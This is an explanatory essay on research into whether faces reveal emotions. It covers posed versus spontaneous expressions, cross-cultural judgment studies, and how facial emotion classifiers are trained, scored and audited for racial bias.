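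Straulino and colleagues found that the mouth widened faster and farther in posed smiles than in spontaneous ones, a difference viewers could be picking up on. In the experiment with comedy scenes, the corners of the mouth moved apart at a peak speed of 19 millimeters per second in spontaneous smiles and 34 in posed ones. In the experiment with videos of laughing people, the peak speeds were 19 and 48. The mouth widened by about 5 millimeters in spontaneous smiles and by 8 to 10 in posed ones.

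These experiments were small, with 17 and 25 participants, and everyone posed after watching the videos. They posed while looking at a photograph of a smiling face from Ekman and Friesen's collection, so some may have been copying a particularly broad smile. If the photograph came from *Pictures of Facial Affect*, that smile was probably spontaneous. The posed smiles were faster in the second experiment than in the first, although the instructions were the same, which suggests that what people have just seen affects how they pose.

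How posed and spontaneous expressions differ also depends on the emotion. Straulino and colleagues describe research that tracked faces on video and found that posed and spontaneous disgust differed in shape, whereas amusement and surprise differed in how the movement unfolded. A photograph could show the difference for disgust but not for amusement or surprise.

### Actors who received a story instead of an emotion word

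Posers may fall back on stereotypes because an instruction like "show anger" gives them so little detail. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 of the photographs that Howard Schatz had taken of actors for two books of portraits. Schatz had given the actors detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley.

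A group of 839 people read the scenarios without seeing the pictures and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. The researchers assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion, and three experts listed the action units (AUs) in the photographs. The researchers then calculated how well each face matched the configuration proposed for its emotion:

match score = 2 × number of shared action units / total number of action units in both lists

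Suppose an actor lowers the brows (AU4), tightens the lids (AU7), raises the upper lip (AU10) and parts the lips (AU25). The proposed angry face combines AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23. Each list has four units and they share two, so the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = .50, where 1 is a perfect match.

The median score was below .40 for nine of the 13 emotions. It reached .50 for happiness and .44 for fear and surprise. Awe had the highest score, .63, but only two scenarios were in that category. The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios. The match did not improve when the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenarios.

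About half of the scowls came from anger scenarios, so a viewer could not be sure that a scowl meant anger. But only 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%, were about anger, so a scowl more than doubled the chance that the actor was playing an angry person.

Le Mau and colleagues also had a computer group the scenarios by their ratings, without assigning each one to a single emotion, to see whether other categories would fit the faces better. The actors' faces were at least moderately alike in 34 of the 80 groups. Only one of these resembled a single standard category, fear. However, most of the groups with the best-matching faces contained only two to four pictures, and small sets of similar faces are easier to find than large ones.

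Two further groups of volunteers rated the photographs, one with the scenarios and one without. When people saw a face together with its scenario, their ratings were closer to the ratings of the scenario alone (a median correlation of .84) than to those of the face alone (.66). The scenario had more influence than the face for every emotion except anger. The ratings of the face alone and the scenario alone correlated at just .37, so people who saw only the picture often got a different impression from people who read only the scenario.

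These results show that a face can portray anger convincingly without scowling, and that viewers use a story when they have one. They don't show how often angry people scowl, because the actors were performing for a portrait photographer who may have preferred unusual faces. Elfenbein and colleagues avoided professional actors in their study partly because acting schools can influence how performers show emotion. The ratings may also exaggerate how much context matters, since a written scenario is much more explicit than a real situation, and some raters may have paid more attention to the text than to the face.

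### What a single frame leaves out

Le Mau and colleagues couldn't code some movements because they worked from photographs. The configurations proposed for pride and shame consist entirely of head and eye movements, such as lowering the head, and a still doesn't show whether a head has just moved. For these emotions, the researchers used simulation to estimate how well the photographed faces matched the proposed configurations.

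A still also leaves out when a movement began, how long it lasted and what came before and after it. The table gives invented mouth widths for four people at quarter-second intervals. Each person is photographed at the middle measurement, when the corners of the mouth are 65 millimeters apart and the lips are slightly open. The smile in the photographs is similar in size to those Straulino and colleagues recorded.

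| What the person is doing | ½ second before | ¼ second before | Photograph | ¼ second after | ½ second after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "me too" | 61 mm | 63 mm | 65 mm | 60 mm | 57 mm |
| Straining to open a jar | 62 mm | 65 mm | 65 mm | 65 mm | 65 mm |
| Letting a smile fade | 69 mm | 67 mm | 65 mm | 63 mm | 62 mm |
| Resting, with a naturally wide mouth | 65 mm | 65 mm | 65 mm | 65 mm | 65 mm |

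On video, the speaker's mouth widens for one vowel and narrows for the next, while the smile shrinks steadily. In the photographs, all four mouths have the same width. A viewer could tell from the video that the third person wasn't speaking, but couldn't be sure that the person had been happy.

Facial movements that look emotional in a still image often have other causes. Many people greet a friend by quickly raising their eyebrows. A photograph of that moment would show the raised brows of surprise, and only the speed of the movement and the friend's arrival would explain them. The Northeastern University news article *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes someone with a furrowed brow and narrowed eyes who has forgotten their reading glasses and is trying to read a menu. Barrett and colleagues report that newborns raise their eyebrows because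 they are opening their mouths, and make the slanted brows of the sad configuration when they try to lift their heads.

A single photograph doesn't show the person's resting face, which causes a different kind of error. In Straulino and colleagues' experiments, posed smiles stretched the mouth to about 71 millimeters on average and spontaneous ones to about 67. Mouths differ in width, so a photograph of a 69-millimeter smile could show a small movement of a wide mouth or a large movement of a narrow one. The eyebrows differed by only about half a millimeter between posed and spontaneous smiles, far too small a difference to notice without knowing where that person's eyebrows usually are.

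Skin creates the same problem. The wrinkles beside the eyes in the happy configuration, and the fold beside the nose in some versions of the sad one, can become permanent with age, so a viewer may not be able to tell from one photograph of an older person whether a muscle has just made a fold or it is always there. Dawel and colleagues cite evidence that differences in skin texture and facial structure between age groups, sexes and cultures can affect how people recognize emotions. The standard photographs are poorly suited to studying this because they mostly show young White adults. An app could reduce such errors by comparing each selfie with a neutral picture of the same user.

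Even a face at rest can seem to express emotion. In the early 20th century, the Soviet filmmaker Lev Kuleshov showed audiences an actor's neutral face after different scenes, such as a bowl of soup or a dead woman in a coffin, and the emotion they saw in the face changed with the scene. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain why some people's resting faces look hostile to others.

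Video shows timing and movement, which a still image lacks. Dawel and colleagues cite research in which the timing of a smile strongly affected whether viewers found it genuine, and a study suggesting that people may be better at telling spontaneous surprise from posed surprise when they see it move. But telling genuine expressions from posed ones is a narrower skill than recognizing what someone feels. Cong and colleagues used video throughout, and their viewers still identified fewer than one in five of the spontaneous emotions.

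### The case for posed stills

Researchers had good reasons for using posed photographs. To test whether a lowered brow makes a face look angry, an experimenter needs pictures that differ in the brow but have the same lighting, gaze and head position. Pictures of spontaneous expressions rarely match that closely. Elfenbein and colleagues add that posing gives everyone the same emotion to communicate, whereas an event that angers one participant may amuse another. Poses are also useful for studying what people in a culture consider a normal display of an emotion.

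Dawel and colleagues accept that posed pictures are useful when an experiment needs tight control. But they point out that modern statistical methods can account for differences in lighting or gaze after the pictures are taken, and that collections of spontaneous faces are now easy to obtain.

Some defenders make the stronger claim that posed photographs copy the physical form of real expressions, so it doesn't matter whether the models felt anything. This claim is mainly about the sets of photographs that Ekman and his colleagues made by telling models which muscles to move. Dawel and colleagues say that these instructions came from studying real expressions. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* gives the claim less support, saying that the researchers specified the prototypes by combining theories, findings and intuitions.

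The standard sets of posed expressions also omit tears and blushing, and none includes a sad person looking down, although viewers read a lowered gaze as sad. A more accurate set could add these details, but it would still need to show how often each expression occurs. If people seldom make the full expression when they feel an emotion, a set in which every angry person scowls gives viewers the wrong idea of what angry people usually look like and gives any software trained on it unrepresentative examples.

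## What people see in photographs of faces

In a judgment study, observers say what a face expresses. Observers usually agree about the standard posed photographs, and supporters of basic emotion theory have long treated this agreement as evidence that each emotion has its own facial expression. But how much observers agree depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### The standard experiment

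In the classic version, a participant sees a photograph of a face, such as a scowling one, and picks one word from a short list, usually the six basic emotion categories. Researchers call this forced choice. Barrett and colleagues prefer "choice-from-array", which also covers the reverse, where the participant hears a word or a short story and points to one of several faces. The researcher then counts how often people give the expected answer. With six words, a participant guessing at random would give that answer about 17% of the time.

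The largest summary of such experiments is a 2002 meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady, which pooled 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants. According to Barrett and colleagues, people agreed strongly (70% to 90%) on all six categories when they judged posed faces from their own culture. For faces from other cultures, agreement was moderate (40% to 69%).

Some facial expressions are harder to identify than others. In a 1989 experiment by David Matsumoto and Paul Ekman, 71% of Americans but only 31% of Japanese participants identified photographs of fear as fear. About half of the Japanese participants called them surprise, which is understandable because the two expressions look so similar. Answers also differ within a country. *Education and the Attribution of Emotion to Facial Expressions* (2013) found that Americans without a university education were less likely than university-educated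 ones to call the "fear face" scared or the "disgust face" disgusted, but more likely to call the "anger face" angry and the "sad face" sad.

The 2002 meta-analysis has two large gaps. Only four of its studies asked people to label spontaneous expressions. Most of its studies also didn't report specificity, for example how often people chose "anger" for faces that weren't scowling. If participants call most unpleasant faces angry, they will agree that a scowl is angry without having learned much from it.

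### What a list of words does

Participants who choose from a list of emotions can see which answers the researcher has in mind. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* gives the example of someone cackling with amusement. If the options are amusement, anger, sadness and boredom, the answer is obvious even to a person who would never have thought of the word "amusement". The standard list of six emotions has the same weakness, since happiness is the only clearly pleasant option. A participant who can tell that a smile is pleasant will choose happiness without having to decide whether the person looks happy, proud, relieved or merely polite.

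Participants can also work by elimination. Suppose someone recognizes four of the six standard faces but has no idea about the other two:

- If they have to supply their own words and leave those two blank, they give the expected answer for 4 of 6 faces, or 67%.
- If they choose from the list and guess blindly among all six words for the two difficult faces, their average rises to 72%.
- If they first cross off the four words they have used, they only have to decide which of the two remaining words goes with which face. They will get both right half the time, which raises their average to 83%.

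They understand the faces the same way in all three cases. Real participants seem to reason like this. DiGirolamo and Russell found in 2017 that people favor words they haven't chosen on earlier trials, which inflates agreement.

Matching tasks can produce agreement even about an expression that means nothing. Nelson and Russell (*A facial expression of pax*, 2015) tested 120 children aged 2 to 10 with an invented expression, a puffed-up face like a blowfish, and the nonsense word "pax". The children matched the two about as well as they matched the standard faces to emotion words. Nelson and Russell call this "illusory recognition". Another research team invented vocal sounds for emotions that have no single-word name in English, Mandarin or Hadza, a Tanzanian language. Participants from the three cultures didn't recognize the sounds when they answered in their own words, but consistently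 matched them to the intended emotions when they chose from a list.

In free labeling, participants describe a face in their own words instead of choosing from a list. A scowl might prompt "angry", but also "confused", "hungry" or "wanting to avoid a social interaction". According to Barrett and colleagues, agreement in cities around the world then falls to moderate levels for posed faces and is weak (20% to 39%) for spontaneous ones. Because these figures come from different studies, differences in the participants and photographs may explain part of the drop.

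In free labeling, researchers have to decide which answers count. Their list of synonyms affects the result, for example if it counts "annoyed" as anger but not "upset". Strict scoring can make people seem to disagree when they have only chosen different words for a similar impression.

A compromise is to keep the list of emotion words but add a "no/other emotion" option. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* cites earlier research in which this option didn't change agreement on the expected word but stopped people from agreeing on a wrong one. That is good evidence that forced choice doesn't create all of the agreement. But "other" is vague, and Barrett and colleagues note that people routinely choose specific words outside the usual six when researchers offer them.

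Researchers can also avoid photographs and ask people to judge thousands of random facial movements on a computer-generated head. By combining the movements that a participant labels "anger", they can reconstruct how that participant thinks anger looks. One such study in Britain and China found 62 distinct patterns, with several for each emotion. The patterns fell into four broad groups that partly resembled the standard faces. People therefore share some beliefs about expressions, but those beliefs are more varied than a set of six faces can show.

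### From the Fore to the Trobriand Islands

Americans and Japanese people might agree about a scowl because they have seen the same films. To rule this out, Ekman and his colleagues went to New Guinea in the late 1960s and tested the Fore, who had little contact with the West. In some of the experiments, a translator told a story such as "He is looking at something which smells bad" and the participant picked the matching face from two or three photographs. Barrett and colleagues count five samples from remote Pacific societies in this period in which participants chose from a set of options, and all five strongly supported universal recognition. But with only two or three photographs, a participant who guessed would be right half or a third of the time.

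Results were much less consistent when participants could answer in their own words. Richard Sorenson, an anthropologist who had worked with Ekman, published free-labeling results in 1975. The only recurring finding was that people called smiles happy, and the photographs included no other pleasant emotion. Similarly, the American students who judged Fore villagers' own poses did well with happiness but only about as well as guessing with fear.

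For more than thirty years, almost nobody repeated this work in isolated societies. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues repeated it with the Himba, who herd cattle and goats in northwestern Namibia. They gave each participant 36 photographs of six African American people, each posing five emotions and a neutral face, and asked them to sort the photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. Half the participants heard a list of six words (the five emotions and "neutral") and the rest heard none. The researchers ran the same experiment with visitors to a science museum in Boston.

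Without the words, the Himba tended to group smiles together and wide-eyed faces together, but they mixed scowls, frowns and wrinkled noses. The Americans separated the scowls but also mixed frowns with wrinkled noses. With the words, the Americans produced six fairly clean groups, but the Himba still didn't.

The two groups also described their piles differently. After sorting without a list, Americans used an average of 4.5 emotion words each, and the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something. A viewer can accurately say that a person is laughing without claiming to know what the person feels.

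Gendron and colleagues calculated how many of the faces from each category ended up in piles where that category was in the majority. The average was 50% for the Himba and 67% for the Americans. The 50% is hard to interpret because the researchers had no way to calculate what random sorting would produce. They base their claim that words shape perception mainly on the grouping patterns. On the numerical score, the list raised consistency only from 54% to 59% across both cultures, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

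The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea disagreed with Western observers about the gasping face. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed six faces to 72 young people aged 9 to 15. They asked half to point to the person who felt a given emotion, and the other half to point to the person who was sending a given social message, such as a threat. The participants could reject all the faces or say they didn't know. The table shows how often they picked the face that Western theories predict.

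| Face | Picked for the expected emotion | Picked for the expected social message |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Happiness: 100% | Invitation: 67% |
| Frown | Sadness: 53% | Request for help: 17% |
| Gasp | Fear: 39% | Submission: 11% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust: 22% | Rejection: 56% |
| Scowl | Anger: 6% | Threat: 6% |

When asked to point to the angry person, 56% of participants chose the gasping face, with wide eyes and an open mouth, that Westerners call afraid, and 69% chose it when asked who was making a threat.

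The researchers hadn't expected this, so they ran a second experiment with a different task and a new model. They asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four people was about to attack. Of the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47%. Crivelli and colleagues point out that observers have seen gasping faces used as threats in several small-scale societies, and that Māori performers make a similar face, with the tongue out, in some traditional dances.

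The results from the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, are mixed. Barrett and colleagues report that Hadza participants who heard a story about an emotion and chose between two faces did better than chance if one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Those with some schooling, or who spoke Swahili, gave the expected answers more consistently. Of the 27 with the least outside contact, only 12 reliably matched the gasping face to a story about fear. In free labeling, 65% called the scowl angry, a high rate for that method. But the Hadza often used the same word for frowns, gasps and wrinkled noses, so the word wasn't specific to the scowl.

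### What the defenders reply

In 1994, Ekman answered the criticism of forced choice by pointing out that researchers had obtained comparable results when participants matched faces to short stories or responded freely, according to the summary in Matsumoto and Ekman (2004). The free responses give his reply some support, since agreement in literate societies drops without a list to choose from but doesn't disappear. The stories give it weaker support, because a participant who hears about a bad smell and sees three faces is still choosing from a short list, and the story supplies the idea of disgust.

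Defenders also argue that critics give too much weight to a few unusual results. Jessica Tracy, a psychologist who has tested people in a remote part of Burkina Faso, told Suttie (2017) that studies "across all kinds of cultural groups" had repeated the early findings. In Tracy's own data, agreement was above chance for all the standard faces, though Barrett and colleagues rate it as weak for anger and fear.

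Disa Sauter, another emotion researcher Suttie interviewed, worried with some reason that the Trobriand findings were inconsistent with each other. In *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues (2016) tested other young Trobrianders, who picked the gasping face almost equally often for fear (31%), anger (30%) and disgust (29%). The same team also tested the Mwani of Mozambique, 58% of whom picked it for fear. Reading the gasp as a threat may therefore be a local convention, and its strength seems to depend on the task. That reading still contradicts the claim that people everywhere see fear in that face.

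Much of this dispute is about how much agreement is needed. As Gendron and colleagues explain, more recent theories of universal expressions allow for cultural "dialects" and predict only that strangers from different cultures will agree more often than chance. The evidence mostly supports this modest prediction, at least for smiles. If 30% of viewers choose the expected word from a list of six, agreement is well above chance even though 70% chose another word.

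### Bodies, stories and conversations

Outside an experiment, people rarely see a face without a body or a situation. In 2012 Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov tested how much the body matters, using photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Some participants saw only the face, some only the body, and some the whole picture. They rated how positive or negative the player's feelings seemed. Participants who saw the body, with or without the face, could tell winners from losers, but those who saw only the face could not.

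The researchers then put winners' faces on losers' bodies and the reverse. The ratings matched the body, so the same face looked triumphant in one picture and miserable in another. Viewers of the complete pictures still tended to believe they had seen the emotion in the face.

The photographs showed extreme moments, when players may shout or grimace whether they win or lose, and milder expressions could be easier to read. The researchers also did not ask the players how they felt, but assumed that winners felt positive. In a later study of athletes' faces, Aviezer also concluded that the faces contain information that viewers fail to use. Software might therefore be able to get more from a face alone than people can.

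A story can change the emotion people see in a face as much as a body can. *Are Facial Displays Social?* (Fernández-Dols, Carrera and Russell, 2002) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw an "angry" face and learned that the person was peering at a distant message and struggling with a decision about it. Most then called the person puzzled instead of angry. The scowl suited both explanations, and viewers chose the one that fit the situation. Likewise, in the experiment on actors' portraits, a written scenario usually influenced viewers more than the face did.

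Context also changes how people respond to a smile. Barrett and colleagues describe a game in which participants could cooperate or compete with a computer-generated character. The character followed the same strategy throughout, but participants competed more when it smiled after competing than when it smiled after cooperating. They may have taken the smile after competing for gloating.

Fernández-Dols and colleagues also tested whether viewers associate emotional faces with speech or with thought. They gave people two photographs of the same person, for example one neutral and one smiling, and two versions of a sentence about winning a prize. In one version the person was thinking the sentence, and in the other the person was saying it to John. In the first experiment, 20 Canadian students matched the emotional face with speech in 81% of trials. In the second, 40 Canadian and Spanish students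 did so in 72%. The pattern also held for fear, anger, sadness and disgust. If people thought of a smile simply as a sign of happiness, they would have no particular reason to match it with the spoken version.

In a follow-up, participants didn't find it unnatural for someone to make an emotional face while only thinking, but they thought such faces went better with talking to someone. Viewers can apparently hold something like Fridlund's theory and still answer "happy" when an experimenter shows them a smile and a list of emotions.

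### Agreement about a face, accuracy about a feeling

The "right" answer in a judgment study is usually the emotion the actor intended or was told to show, according to *Subjective and objective difficulty of emotional facial expression perception from dynamic stimuli*. The actor may not have felt it, so even perfect agreement would show only that actors and viewers share a convention for portraying emotions such as fear.

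Dawel and colleagues compare this with research on trustworthiness. Observers' impressions of which strangers look trustworthy affect how they vote and what sentences they give criminals, yet looks are a poor guide to how trustworthy people are. A shared impression of a face can matter even if it is wrong. For example, if friends think someone looks angry, they may keep their distance, whatever the person feels.

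Testing how accurately viewers judge feelings requires people who reported what they felt. In the study of Dutch and Chinese people recalling emotional events, viewers of the silent clips did only a little better than guessing.

Viewers do better when they have an easier question and more information. In *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, young adults rated the feelings of people in videos, and the researchers compared these ratings with the filmed people's own. The average accuracy score was .62, where 1 would be a perfect match, but scores ranged from .21 to .92. Men and women judged about equally well, but scores averaged about .67 for videos of men and .54 for videos of women. That gap could easily be due to the particular people filmed.

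A score of .62 is respectable, but it doesn't apply to still photographs. In such tests, the people on screen are usually talking about something that happened to them, so viewers can use their words and tone of voice. Viewers also only have to judge how good or bad the person feels, not whether an unpleasant feeling is anger, fear or sadness.

Other studies test whether viewers can tell a felt expression from a posed one. *Expression Authenticity* reports that people are much worse at this than at naming the emotion a face displays. In *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions*, people were more likely to say a face was *showing* surprise or sadness when the expression was posed, but more likely to say the person *felt* the emotion when it was genuine. An app developer who asks people what a face shows may therefore get different labels from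 one who asks what the person feels. Viewers were also worse at detecting felt amusement, surprise and disgust in still pictures than in moving ones.

Pain isn't one of the six categories, but it is useful for research because an experimenter can cause it at a known moment. The *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)* contains clips of people being hurt by a laser or a pressure device, and of people pretending to be in pain. Viewers judged 56% to 57% of the genuine clips to be real, but also 63% of the posed ones. With equal numbers of each, a viewer who called a clip genuine would have been right slightly less than half the time.

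## What image classifiers learn, and how they compare with reported feelings

Developers train most facial expression classifiers on photographs that people have labeled with emotion words, then test the software on more photographs labeled the same way. If the labelers mistook a polite smile for happiness, software that perfectly reproduces their labels will make the same mistake, and the test will count it as correct.

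### From a selfie to "sad, 82%"

Software for still images typically turns a selfie into a label in three steps:

1. It finds and aligns the face. One program locates the face and another marks points such as the eyes. The software rotates the picture until the eyes are level, crops it and resizes it.
2. It extracts features. Older systems used formulas that engineers had designed to measure edges and textures. In current ones, a neural network learns during training which patterns in the pixels help to separate the labels.
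3. It scores each label. The last part of the network produces one raw score per label, and a formula usually converts these scores into percentages.

Preparing images for a classifier discards information. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, trained two recent networks on 24 collections of faces after reducing every picture to 224 by 224 pixels in grayscale. Grayscale hides a blush, leveling the eyes hides a sideways tilt of the head, and cropping removes the body and surroundings, which strongly influence human viewers.

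The usual formula for the third step is called softmax:

percentage for a label = e^(raw score for that label) / sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Suppose a selfie gets raw scores of 3.5 for sadness, 1.2 for neutral, 0 for anger, disgust and fear, and −1 for happiness and surprise. The formula gives 82% for sadness, 8% for neutral and about 9% for the other five labels together. Because the percentages have to add up to 100, they depend on which labels the developer included. If the developer added "tired" and it also scored 3.5, sadness would fall to 45% with no change in the picture or the user's feelings.

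Emotion recognition software will produce emotion percentages for any face it detects. In 2005, one program rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026).

During training, the network guesses the label of each picture, and an error measure determines how to adjust the network. A common measure, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the share the network gave to the label people chose. If they labeled the selfie sad, the error is −ln(0.82), or about 0.2. If they labeled it neutral, the error is about 2.5, and training will raise the neutral score for similar pictures. The calculation doesn't include the feelings of the person in the picture.

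A developer can check whether the percentages are calibrated, meaning that people chose "sad" for about 82% of the pictures that score 82% for sadness. But even a perfectly calibrated score only predicts what those people would say. Many scores won't be that well calibrated. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) warn in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* that well-trained models can be very confident and still wrong.

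### Where the labels come from

FER2013, AffectNet and RAF-DB are three widely used collections of training pictures. Their creators gathered images from the web with search queries, and human annotators labeled them. FER2013 has about 36,000 grayscale images of only 48 by 48 pixels. RAF-DB has about 30,000 images. AffectNet has more than a million, of which about 420,000 have labels. Jamróz and colleagues point out that because the pictures were labeled after they were collected, nobody can be certain whether the people in them felt the emotions named in the labels.

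Annotators also disagree with each other, especially about ambiguous faces. Jamróz and colleagues give several reasons. Everyday expressions often mix emotions, but annotators have to choose one. A single picture may not show whether someone is surprised or afraid. And when a face is ambiguous or the image is poor, people lean toward negative readings such as anger.

Collections differ in how much of this disagreement they preserve. Khan and Stinson (2025) report in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* that one part of RAF-DB labels each image with the annotators' most common choice, while another part combines their top two. With only the top label, the network is trained with the same label for a picture that two thirds of the annotators called sad as for one that all of them called sad. Jamróz and colleagues suggest using more annotators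 and removing pictures with uncertain labels. Removing them would probably raise accuracy scores, but partly because the test would no longer include the hardest faces, which classifiers would still encounter in use.

Researchers who build these systems often describe their task more modestly than app makers do. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reviews 167 studies and separates facial expression recognition from facial affect recognition. The first identifies the expression on display. The second tries to infer a hidden state, such as felt emotion or pain, and typically combines the face with other information. The review places AffectNet's labels in the first group because annotators based them on what the face displayed. An app that uses a network trained on AffectNet to tell a user "you feel sad" is attempting the second task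 without any additional evidence of what the user feels.

The difference between matching labels and detecting feelings is clearest in EmoNet-Face, a benchmark of synthetic faces labeled by experts. The faces don't show real people, so there are no feelings for the labels to match. Experts may well label expressions more consistently than casual annotators, but a high score can still only mean that the software agrees with the experts.

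Many of the web photographs also aren't as natural as researchers assume when they describe these collections as "in the wild". Khan and Stinson examined random samples of 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet images and 35.3% of the RAF-DB images to be posed. They counted an image as posed if it met any of these criteria:

- The person was smiling without raised cheeks.
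- The person was a recognizable actor in a film or television scene.
- The background was a single plain color, as in stock photographs.
- The person was looking straight at the camera in bright light that didn't come from the sun.

These criteria can misclassify expressions in both directions. Some people smile spontaneously without raising their cheeks, and those smiles would count as posed under the first criterion. A convincing Duchenne smile posed on a beach could count as spontaneous. Khan and Stinson also sampled equal numbers of each emotion label, whereas happy and neutral faces dominate the full collections. The percentages are therefore rough. But the samples included enough film stills and studio-style portraits to show that not all the expressions in these collections are spontaneous.

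Posed training pictures could even help software recognize the *expression* in a selfie, since people often pose for selfies too. They are less helpful for recognizing feelings, because the people posing may not have felt what their faces showed.

### What the accuracy figures measure

In 2026, Jamróz and colleagues tested three leading models, POSTER++, DAN and DMUE. They trained each model separately on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW (about 92,000 web images), then tested every version on all three datasets. The models had to choose one of the six basic categories or "neutral". The table gives the accuracy of the best model, POSTER++, as the share of pictures it labelled the same way as the annotators.

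| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

The model that scored 92% on RAF-DB scored only 49% on AffectNet. AffectNet is harder, and even the version trained on it scored only 67% there, which accounts for 25 of the 43 points lost. The other 18 were lost because the model had learned from a different collection. On each of the three test sets, the version trained on the same collection scored 15 to 19 points higher than the next best version.

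Differences between the collections cause much of this drop in accuracy. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion differs between collections because each set of annotators followed its own conventions. On AffectNet's pictures, the version trained on RAF-DB mostly confused surprise with fear, and sadness with neutral and disgust. The version trained on ExpW, which contains many neutral faces, labelled too many faces neutral. A mood tracker could therefore change a user's label from "sad" to "neutral" because its developer had switched training sets.

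Accuracy can also hide failures on rare labels. Imagine a test with 70 happy faces, 20 neutral ones and 10 fearful ones. A classifier that gets every happy and neutral face right but calls all the fearful ones neutral has an accuracy of 90%, although it never detects fear. Researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which they calculate for each label and then average:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

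For each label, precision is the share of faces given the label that should have it, and recall is the share of faces that should have the label that are given it. In the example, F1 is 1 for happiness, 0.8 for neutral and 0 for fear, so the average is only 0.6. POSTER++ had an accuracy of 73% but an F1 score of 0.50 when trained and tested on ExpW. On AffectNet's pictures, this version did worst on anger, disgust and fear, the rarest labels in ExpW.

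Gaya-Morey and colleagues used F1 scores to compare many more collections. The table shows some of their results for training and testing on the same collection, averaged over the two networks.

| Collection | Type of expression | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Radboud | Posed | 0.98 |
| FACES | Posed | 0.97 |
| Warsaw set | Posed | 0.93 |
| RAF-DB | Mixed, from the web | 0.76 |
| FER2013 | Mixed, from the web | 0.68 |
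| AffectNet | Mixed, from the web | 0.56 |
| EmoReact | Spontaneous, children | 0.48 |
| LIRIS-CSE | Spontaneous, children | 0.43 |
| BioVidEmo | Spontaneous, mostly younger adults | 0.36 |
| ElderReact | Spontaneous, older adults | 0.22 |

The people in the Radboud photos followed instructions about which parts of the face to move, so a score of 0.98 shows that software can tell such instructed poses apart almost perfectly. It does far worse on all four collections designed to capture spontaneous expressions.

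Factors besides spontaneity probably also lowered the scores on the four spontaneous collections. These collections consist of videos, from which the researchers took single frames. For three of them, they took five frames at equal intervals from each clip and gave every frame the clip's label, so a frame labeled "surprise" could show a face before or after the surprise. CK+, a posed video collection, scored 0.94, but its frames were chosen to show either the neutral face or the target expression. The spontaneous collections are also fairly small. Posing doesn't guarantee a high score, since two of the posed collections reached only 0.61.

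The problem of frames also applies to selfies, because a selfie captures a single moment of a longer emotional episode. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the spontaneous collections are unsuitable for recognizing expressions from static images. Choosing easier training pictures doesn't solve this problem for a developer who wants to recognize spontaneous emotions from selfies.

Multimodal language models process images as well as text. Georgiou and colleagues describe systems that can go beyond a fixed list of labels, follow instructions and explain their answers. Such a model might call a face "wistful" and mention the lowered gaze. This helps with Cowen's objection that six labels are too few, but an explanation of how a face looks isn't evidence of how the person feels. If developers score the model against annotators' labels, its accuracy measures agreement with the annotators,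 as it does for older classifiers.

### Errors that differ by race

Early audits of racial bias in this software were limited. Khan and Stinson mention a 2018 audit by Lauren Rhue that used a small set of test images and only two racial categories. For their own audit, they tested two high-scoring models on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces that observers had sorted into seven racial groups by appearance. One model was trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet. They then sampled up to 50 pictures for each combination of racial group and predicted emotion, and checked whether the people were smiling.

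Of the faces seen as White that the models labeled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4% were smiling. The share was 33% for faces seen as Black, 35.2% for Indian, 35.6% for East Asian and 37.7% for Southeast Asian. The differences between White faces and Latino or Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant. The gap was wider for neutral faces, which made up 32.7% of the negative labels for White faces and between 41.6% and 53.9% for the other six groups.

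These percentages are shares of the negative labels, so they don't show how often a smiling Black person gets a negative label. If one group smiles in more of its photographs, a larger share of its negative labels will fall on smiling faces even if the software makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone. An audit that started with equal numbers of smiling people from each group would avoid this. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who might use the software in security or job interviews, where wrongly labelling someone "angry" could harm them.

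One likely cause is that the training pictures include few people with dark skin. Only 4% of the images that Khan and Stinson sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed people with the darkest skin tones. More varied pictures could reduce such errors, but they wouldn't help if the annotators were biased. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged facial expressions more negatively when they saw the person as belonging to another race. Their samples contained too few dark-skinned people to test whether the labels were biased.

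Older people are also scarce in the training pictures. In the collections Gaya-Morey and colleagues analyzed, 55% of the images showed people between 20 and 40, and only 7% showed people over 60. Sato and Saito's research suggests that older adults' faces may also match their feelings less closely than younger adults' do. If so, adding more pictures of older people would fix only part of the problem.

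### Software compared with what people say they feel

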